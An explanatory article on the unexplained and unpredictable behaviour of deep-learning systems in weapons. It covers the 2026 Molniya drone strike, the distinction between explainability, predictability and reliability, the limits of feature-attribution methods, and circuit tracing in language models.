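# Unexplained and Unpredictable Behaviour of Deep Learning in Weapons Systems

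## Learned models in weapons, and what it means to explain or predict them

Deep learning is a way of making software by training a neural network on data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets instead of a programmer. Armed forces and arms makers use neural networks to identify vehicles, people and buildings in camera images, to steer drones, and to suggest targets to commanders. Many of these networks work well most of the time, but the engineers who train them usually cannot explain a particular output, and they cannot confidently predict how a network will behave in conditions they did not test. In a weapon, these limits affect whether a commander can foresee what an attack will do and whether an opponent can exploit the weapon's errors.

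### How a network gets its weights

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera frame, and passes it through a series of layers. A network with many layers is called "deep". Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. With that function, a layer turns an input x into h = max(0, Wx + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a list of further adjustable numbers. The last layer produces a score for each label the designers chose, such as "military truck" or "person".

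Training usually starts from random weights. People collect examples with the right answer attached; for the recognition software in self-targeting drones this typically means thousands of images, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A computer runs the network on some of the examples and calculates a loss, L, a single number that grows as the scores move away from the right answers. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the computer moves every weight a little in that direction:

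w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers then normally freeze the weights and install the network. Some systems go on changing their weights in use, which makes them harder to anticipate, but most AI systems are static, as Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad points out in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

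Nobody states a rule for identifying a fuel tank during this procedure. The loss measures only whether the answers on the training images are right, so any arithmetic that gives right answers on those images is good enough. If every training photograph of a fuel tank also showed a concrete floor, weights that respond to concrete would lower the loss about as well as weights that respond to tanks.

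An engineer also cannot read the learned rule off the network after training. She can print every weight and follow every multiplication behind a given output, and this trace will be complete and exact. But a vision network commonly has millions of weights. Most of them take part in processing every image, and hardly any individual weight represents something like "cylinder" or "white paint", so no one can use the trace as a reason for the output.

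Autonomous weapons existed well before deep learning, and the older ones do not have this problem. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action (official definitions differ in detail). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, surveyed such weapons in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) and found that they generally ran on simple rules written by programmers. Some loitering munitions, which are a cross between a missile and a drone, attack any radar whose signal matches a stored signature. If one of them hits the wrong radar, an investigator can find the line of code and the signature that led to it.

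### Recognising, steering and advising

A network can do three different jobs in or around a weapon. The most common is recognising objects, in which the network takes an image and outputs a label with a score. A computer small enough to fit on a drone can do this. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a guide from March 2026, describes drones in Ukraine that carry a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, running a vision model that classifies in a split second whether something is a target.

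A network can also control movement. Such a learned controller outputs rudder, thrust or turn commands and works in a closed loop, meaning that each command changes the drone's position and so what the camera shows next. A slightly wrong turn therefore changes the starting point for the next command, whereas a recogniser that mislabels one frame may well get the next one right.

The third job is advice. The software sifts intelligence and proposes targets or plans to a person, who decides whether to act on them. How many mistakes that person catches depends on how much time they have and whether the system gives reasons worth checking. The software often runs in a data centre far from the fighting, but this does not clearly separate advising from attacking. OpenAI said in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon that it would keep its models in the cloud and off devices such as drones, so that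 they could not drive autonomous weapons. According to Transformer, Anthropic, a rival developer, rejected that reasoning because battlefield networks can connect drones to data centres.

### What armed forces field in 2026

The firmest evidence concerns the last stretch of a drone attack, when software on the drone locks on to a target picked by a human operator and completes the strike. Transformer gives the example of the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine from companies led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile news outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until the summer of 2026 armies used machine vision at scale only in this final stage. It is less clear how well the software aims. Transformer reports that such drones are less accurate than skilled humans, while International Business Times relays developers'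 claim that self-targeting drones can be more precise than a human pilot in battlefield conditions, but neither gives figures.

Claims that drones choose their own targets are newer and need more care. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026), published in the Kyiv Post on 3 July 2026, reported that Russia was sending large numbers of AI-enabled Molniya attack drones over the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Czech news site Novinky attributes the claim of mass use to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, who said the drones could finish an attack under heavy jamming (*Rusové v Záporoží hromadně nasadili autonomní drony s AI*, 2026). They could do this even if a human had picked the target before the jamming began.

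On 6 July a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on the attack on 24 August, relying on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza lists their evidence. The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was not encrypted, so the experts could view stored terrain images, which the drone could use to hold its course, and code that showed what kinds of object its makers had trained it to recognise and attack. The investigators concluded that a person had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that the software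 was meant to pick the exact target, probably propane tanks, on arrival.

The evidence that the software selected targets comes more from the code on the module than from the missing antenna. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, notes that a drone without an antenna could simply be flying a pre-programmed route. The reporters saw and photographed two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the pictures were its own. The wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article, and everyone who examined the wreckage worked for one side in the war. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented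 case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she adds the condition that the findings hold up, which seems right.

The drone also missed its target. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* also describes a failure to get round a building. The three people therefore died because of how the drone flew, regardless of how its recogniser had classified the propane tanks. Meduza's account does not describe the software that steered the final approach, and there is no good reason to blame a learned controller in particular.

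Ukraine has also tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters in autonomous mode killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024. Areej cites a June 2026 report that ten "Terminator" drones lost their communications link and then found and attacked targets on their own. That report relies on a claim by a Ukrainian drone developer, who has an interest in being believed.

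Public evidence on AI targeting advice is limited. Areej writes that AI-assisted systems helped American forces reach the pace of Operation Epic Fury, the strikes on Iran in early 2026, in which US Central Command claimed more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Her claim about AI is plausible but unproven, because she names no system, task or source, and a target list that planners had drawn up over months could produce the same pace. The use of AI in Gaza is better documented but disputed. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that investigative journalists described AI systems that the Israeli military used to generate targets, while Israel denied that AI selected targets without human involvement and released little about how the systems work.

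### Explainability, predictability and reliability

The Ukrainian experts could read the code in the Molniya and learn which classes of object its makers wanted it to attack. The code would not tell them whether the network would also classify a white water tank as a propane tank, or why. The first is a question of prediction and the second is one of explanation, but public debate often treats them as the same question.

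In September 2020 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study that distinguishes predictability from understandability. Its announcement, *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), said that both were central to the debate on autonomous weapons, but that it was unclear what either word meant for an intelligent system or how anyone could measure it. The study starts from the demands that a system should behave as people expect and that its reasons for doing so should be intelligible.

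Explainability, which covers what Holland Michel calls understandability, is how far a person can get true and usable reasons for a system's output. A full printout of the system's multiplications would be true but unusable, and a simple story about the shape of the tank may be false even if people can use it. Terms vary, and Marijan uses "interpretability" for what the operator grasps and "explainability" for a technical account of how the system reaches its decisions. A research field called explainable AI tries to supply such accounts. Wood, a philosopher who writes on military AI, quotes a definition of the field's aim as making artificial systems understandable to "human stakeholders".

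Predictability is how well a person can say beforehand what a system will do in given conditions. It depends on the person and the setting as much as on the machine, which is why Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that neither predictability nor understandability is static or measurable on one universal scale. A network with frozen weights gives the same scores for the same frame every time, apart from rounding differences. Its behaviour is still hard to predict because each new frame differs slightly from every earlier one, and nobody has a short rule for how that difference will affect the scores.

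Reliability is how often a system does what its makers intend under stated conditions. The ICRC similarly distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Suppose a recogniser labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, a reliability of 95 per cent. If the 50 errors follow no pattern that anyone can find, a user can only assume that the next image has a 95 per cent chance of being labelled correctly. If the errors are instead the only 50 images with snow in them, the reliability is the same, but a user who knows the pattern can foresee every error and avoid using the weapon in snow. Without knowing the pattern, a user could deploy it in snow expecting 95 per cent accuracy and find that it labels every image wrongly.

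Two complaints about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, differ in the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that they were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which is a claim about how often the models fail. Transformer's complaint is about predictability, since there is no sure way to tell in advance what these models will be good or bad at on a battlefield.

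Explainability, predictability and reliability can each be present without the others, as three familiar objects show.

| System | Can a person explain how it works? | Can a person predict what it will do? | Can it be reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Yes: enough weight on the plate sets it off | What sets it off, yes; who, and on what day, no | Yes, if the fuze seldom fails |
| Double pendulum (one rod hanging from another) | Yes: the laws of motion give exact equations | For large swings, only a short time ahead | It has no task to succeed or fail at |
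| Image-recognition network | Only in part | The average, in conditions like those of the test; often not the single case | Yes, in conditions like those of the test |

The ICRC also distinguishes between knowing the process by which a system works and knowing the outcome. The outcomes of all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, because something in their surroundings triggers them. A land mine, for example, works by a known process, but its user can't know who will set it off. In the ICRC's view, machine learning makes the process less predictable too. A reliable weapon can still harm civilians, as when a mine works as designed and explodes under a child.

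A system can be fully explained and still be hard to predict. The double pendulum has known equations of motion, but in large swings, two starts that differ by a tiny amount δ drift apart roughly as δ·e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a positive constant for that motion. A forecast therefore stays within a tolerance Δ only until about t = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ), and each tenfold improvement in measuring the start extends it by only about 2.3/λ. Similarly, even if researchers fully understood a network's inner workings, that would not tell them how a drone running it would perform in gusts and smoke.

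### Predicting without an explanation

When nobody can usefully explain a network's outputs, a commander who wants to know what the weapon will do has to rely on tests or mathematical proofs. These cover only the conditions that the testers set up or the inputs that the proof specifies. In war, the weapon will also encounter other conditions, because weather, smoke and damage vary endlessly and because opponents try to create situations it wasn't tested for or proven to handle, so some failures will come without warning.

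UNIDIR reached much the same conclusion in "Known Unknowns", its 2021 study of the data that autonomous systems collect. According to UNIDIR's (2023) summary, battlefields are too harsh, changeable and hostile for a system to rely on getting data like those used in its development, so it will inevitably fail in ways that cannot be anticipated. Spazian and colleagues add that testing cannot necessarily validate a complex system against every problem it may meet in a complex environment, and that technical remedies may fall short or create new risks.

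Each step of this argument can be disputed. Explanation methods may reveal more than the first step allows. The gap between tested and actual conditions also depends on the weapon's job. The ICRC accepts that limits on a weapon's task, area and time of operation make its effects more predictable, and a network that guards a ship against incoming missiles encounters far less variety than one that searches a city for propane tanks. A simpler mechanism might catch some failures that nobody foresaw. The word "inevitable" also gives no failure rate. All weapons and gunners fail sometimes, so a commander choosing between them needs to know how often each one fails and what it hits when it does.

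## Explaining a single decision of a network

Suppose a drone's recogniser labels a white water tank "propane tank" and an investigator wants to know why. The usual tool is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For an image, the parts are normally pixels, and software displays their scores as a coloured overlay called a heat map or saliency map. If the highest scores fall on the concrete under the tank, the investigator has reason to suspect the training photographs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Defense Department's AI office and its contractors, treats explainability as one way to control risk and warns that its absence makes failures harder to diagnose.

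### Gradients and baselines

The simplest attribution method uses the same calculus as training, but keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the network's score F changes with each pixel x_i. These derivatives, ∂F/∂x_i, form the gradient, and a gradient heat map shows the pixels where a tiny change would change the score most.

A tiny change can be the wrong thing to measure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input:

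f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input and increasing it raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen in a recogniser whose score is already close to its maximum.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, typically a black image. The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image and accumulates the gradients on the way:

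IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output, a property called completeness.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path passes through the points 2α, and the slope of f is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and x gets a credit of (2 − 0) · 1/2 = 1. With a baseline of 1, the path from 1 to 2 crosses only the flat part of f, so the integral and the credit are both 0. Both results are correct for the same function and input, since moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1 and moving it from 1 to 2 changes nothing. But a reader who sees only the second result could easily conclude that the network ignores x.

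No baseline is obviously right for real images either. With a black baseline, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients gives these pixels no credit, however much the network's score depends on them. This matters when the image contains a dark vehicle or the shadow beside it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory and divide the credit by a different rule. Start with every feature at its baseline value and switch the features to their real values one at a time. Each switch changes the output by some amount, which depends on the features already switched. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its amounts over all possible orders. If N is the set of n features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their real values, then

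φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular method SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that only one method in a certain class of scoring methods has a set of properties they considered desirable.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a real input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. Shapley values average over both orders of switching the inputs from baseline to real value. The output rises only at the second switch, so each input gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues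 call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". Uniqueness proofs don't settle it, because they show only that one method fits a chosen list of properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claim for integrated gradients. They then prove four versions of the claim from different lists of properties.

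Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and no computer can go through 10,000! orders, so software samples some of them or groups pixels into blocks. The calculation also needs half-blacked-out images, which may be unlike anything in the training data. If so, the scores partly reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images.

Weapons that search a scene usually need an object detector, which draws boxes around several objects instead of giving the whole image one label. Each explanation therefore has to be about one box. *BSED* (2023) describes one method, D-RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures how closely the new detections match the original detection. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) still found few methods made for detectors.

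### Do heat maps depend on what the network learned?

A heat map that traces the outline of a vehicle looks convincing, but an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training, also traces the outline. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed how similar the two could look and, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. They used trained networks, including Inception v3, an image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs. Starting at the output end, they replaced the weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, and redrew the heat map after each replacement. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change.

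Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The correlation between the original and new scores, taking their signs into account, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map after several more blocks, and so would have missed the change if judging by eye.

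In a second test the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong answers. On new images these networks did no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a network's integrated-gradients maps for legitimate ones.

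In reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. When an image held several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful on other images. Passing it is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same two tests to detectors.

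### Deletion tests and learned controllers

A more demanding check is to delete the highest-scoring parts of the input and see whether the output changes. Something must replace the deleted parts, however, and a grey patch may change the output for reasons unrelated to the missing content. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining networks on images with the high-scoring pixels removed, and found that several attribution methods ranked pixels hardly better than at random. The study also notes that the results of deletion tests depend on the size of the deleted patches and on what replaces them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training the model on masked inputs from the start, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it when it is tested.

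Two evaluations from 2026 ran deletion tests on networks that choose actions. One of them, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), examined networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. Altering the stop with the highest attribution score changed the network's decision in about 47 to 52 per cent of steps, compared with 12 to 27 per cent in networks with random weights, so the scores carried information about what the trained networks had learned. But three methods (gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) came within two percentage points of each other on this test while highlighting different kinds of input. Two investigators who chose different methods could therefore give different accounts of the same decision, and both could defend their choice with good test results.

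*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tested robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In a closed loop, an input that barely affects the next command may decide whether the task succeeds, so the researchers deleted the highest-ranked inputs and reran the whole task from the same starting point. They compared a ranking based on the outcome of the whole task with one based on the immediate change in the robot's action. Measured by how much the deletions reduced success, the outcome-based ranking scored 0.81 and the action-based ranking 0.67. When the researchers instead kept only the highest-ranked inputs and deleted the rest, even the best ranking scored only 0.10. For a drone with a learned controller, this suggests that a heat map of one frame is a poor guide to why the flight ended as it did.

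### What a score cannot reveal

Some of these failures have a mathematical cause. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that are complete, in the sense above, and linear. Linear roughly means that a feature that acts independently of the others gets the score it would get on its own. Users often want to use attribution scores to predict how the output would change if a feature changed somewhat, for instance whether the "truck" score would drop if the road were darker. The paper shows that for flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, predictions based on these attribution scores may be no better than guessing.

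The one-input example shows why. Compare three functions:

- f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), as before
- g(x) = x/2
- h(x) = 2x up to x = 1, and 3 − x after that

All three functions equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, every complete method therefore gives x a credit of 1 at x = 2. But if x increases slightly from 2, f stays the same, g rises and h falls, so someone who knows only the credit can't tell how the output will change.

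The general proof works similarly. For any two behaviours near the input, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models that behave in those two ways and receive the same score, by bending each model in the region between the input and the baseline. They state the result in terms of a user who tries to tell the behaviours apart. If sensitivity is the user's worst-case chance of recognising one behaviour and specificity the worst-case chance of recognising the other, then

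specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a user who ignores the score and tosses a coin does equally well, with one half for each.

Real training may never produce functions as awkward as those in the worst case, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used attribution scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test may understate what people can learn from a heat map, because it scored single pixels and people look at whole regions.

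*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 features inside a language model with the effects of artificially altering those features. The scores had a modest correlation, about 0.26, with the size of the effect and essentially none with its direction. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated, as a vehicle and its usual surroundings are.

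Anyone with access to the network can find out how it responds to a change by making the change and running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the feature may move by up to δ, and a change in output of at least ε counts as important. Then n random trials detect an important feature with probability

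1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a 92 per cent chance. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and the researchers estimate that ten features would take roughly 20,000. An engineer can therefore test a few well-chosen suspicions but not every combination of pixels.

### Finding a recogniser that relies on the background

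Attribution is useful for choosing which suspicions to test, as in the well-studied case of radar recognition of military vehicles. The US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, released the standard test set, MSTAR, in the late 1990s. It contains radar images of ten types of vehicle, and deep networks identify about 99 per cent of the images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, recounts that Heiligers and Huizing drew Grad-CAM maps for a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that for six of the ten types it relied on clutter, the radar reflections from the ground around the vehicle.

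Shapley values have revealed the same fault. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) treated each radar image as three features: the target, its shadow and the clutter. Three features can be added in only six orders, so their Shapley values are quick to compute, whereas computing them for single pixels is impractical. The values showed that networks used the clutter to identify targets, and one network relied on differences in the background early in its training.

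Shaya then tested the suspicion without using an attribution method. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. A modern network trained and tested on these frames still classified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, networks reached 63.3 per cent accuracy without the vehicle, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

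These networks were trained on blanked images, so unfamiliar input does not explain their results. The results show that the background can be used to identify the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it this way. Tests on new terrain provide better evidence of that. Shaya trained networks on two simple types of terrain and tested them on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8 per cent with whole images and 30.8 per cent with the background removed in both training and testing. The network trained on whole images had evidently learned something about the old terrain that misled it on the new terrain.

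Heat maps helped here because the engineers had a specific fault in mind, could compare many images, and could confirm the finding by experiment. An operator with one heat map and a few seconds has none of these advantages.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such decisions call for interpretable models. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, she writes, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know in which cases. Even an accurate heat map doesn't show how the network uses the highlighted area. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence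 for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin acknowledges that even after-the-fact explanations would have exposed an X-ray model that picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image.

Rudin proposes using models whose own calculations a person can follow, and denies that these are generally less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS did. Rudin suspects that simple models can often match complex ones in this way. Limited data usually fit many models almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

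Unlike age or number of offences, the brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor easy to understand. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. For images, she proposes prototype networks. During training, such a network selects parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares each part of a new photograph with each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species. These similarities are the actual basis of the score, and she reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

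The bird results count against the usual reply, in its general form, that interpretable models have not matched deep networks on raw images. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a brief on military AI for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says that models with built-in explanations scale poorly and that better-performing systems remain harder to explain, but it gives no measurements. However, the prototype network performs comparably to deep networks by using one to turn pixels into the quantities it compares. A user could see that the network matched part of an image to a prototype of a truck's cab without learning why. A clear photograph of one bird is also much easier to classify than a small, half-hidden vehicle seen from a moving drone.

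Methods that explain an ordinary network's decisions after training, using concepts such as "wheel" or "feather", have the same problem. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested leading methods of this kind on three image tasks and found that their explanations did not faithfully reproduce the networks' behaviour.

Researchers are still developing interpretable designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier with built-in heat maps that change when its weights are randomised, as they should under Adebayo's test. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) claims to combine accuracy with transparent reasoning in a radar target recogniser, which it says earlier deep-learning systems failed to do. Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report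 how accurate interpretable alternatives are on the same task. A defence ministry could write this requirement into its contracts for target recognition without waiting for research to settle the dispute.

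## Explaining the inner workings and stated reasoning of large models

An attribution score relates an input to an output but does not describe the computation inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out that computation. Its most ambitious studies concern large language models, which armed forces can use for advice and planning. A language model takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and scores every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

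*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". There is strong evidence that explanation lags behind the models' development. The common claim that this lag is growing as the models improve is much less clear.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

A neuron is a unit that computes one of the sums in a layer. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes a single neuron hard to interpret. Researchers think one reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

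Suppose a layer passes on only two numbers but has to record three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction:

- truck: (1, 0)
- bridge: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

All three concepts change the first number, so no single label fits it. But if only a truck is present, multiplying (1, 0) by the three directions gives scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and dropping the negative scores leaves the truck. If all three concepts are present, the numbers add up to (0, 0), which no longer shows that any of them is there. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

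A sparse autoencoder uses this fact to recover the directions. It is a second network that takes the activity x of one layer and tries to rebuild it from a much longer list of numbers, a, most of which are zero. In its basic form,

a = max(0, W₁x + b) and x̂ = W₂a

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ

The first term grows when the copy x̂ differs from the original, and the second grows when many entries of a are active. Each entry is a feature, which in this field means a pattern inside the network rather than a part of the input, as it did in feature attribution. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

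A sparse autoencoder can reveal that a layer represents "Texas", but not how later layers use that information. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the neurons' calculations. Each of its features reads the activity at one layer and helps reproduce the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement model, which behaves roughly like the original but uses features that people can often label.

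### Tracing a circuit and testing it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered Austin. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas or memorised a similar sentence.

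To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, in which points stand for active features and arrows for the effect of one feature on another. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes between the two features. For this to work, the researchers held fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. They also added "error nodes" for whatever the features failed to reproduce. With these adjustments, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input.

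Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential points, typically leaving a tenth of them and losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained. People then group similar features by hand. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

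The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a more demanding test than deleting part of an image, because the explanation has to predict the new answer as well as the loss of the old one.

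Predictions of this kind can fail even in simple arithmetic. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one group of features that worked out the last digit and another that estimated the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers had also mislabelled several features at first, which they discovered by plotting the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Such a complete check is impossible for questions about politics or tactics.

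### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of how the model produced its output for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successful ones. Anthropic said in 2025 that each circuit took a few hours of human work to understand, for prompts of only tens of words, whereas an intelligence file can run to thousands.

The features also leave part of the activity out. Ameisen and colleagues measured this for their largest transcoders on two models:

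| | Research model with 18 layers | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

The errors build up from layer to layer. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, although the researchers had left out the easiest ones. When they made the same small change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers.

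With an error of 21.7 per cent, researchers may still not understand the other 78.3 per cent, and the missing part may be important. When the team used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, the model refused. Nearly all the points on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. A military user would most want an explanation for unusual inputs like this.

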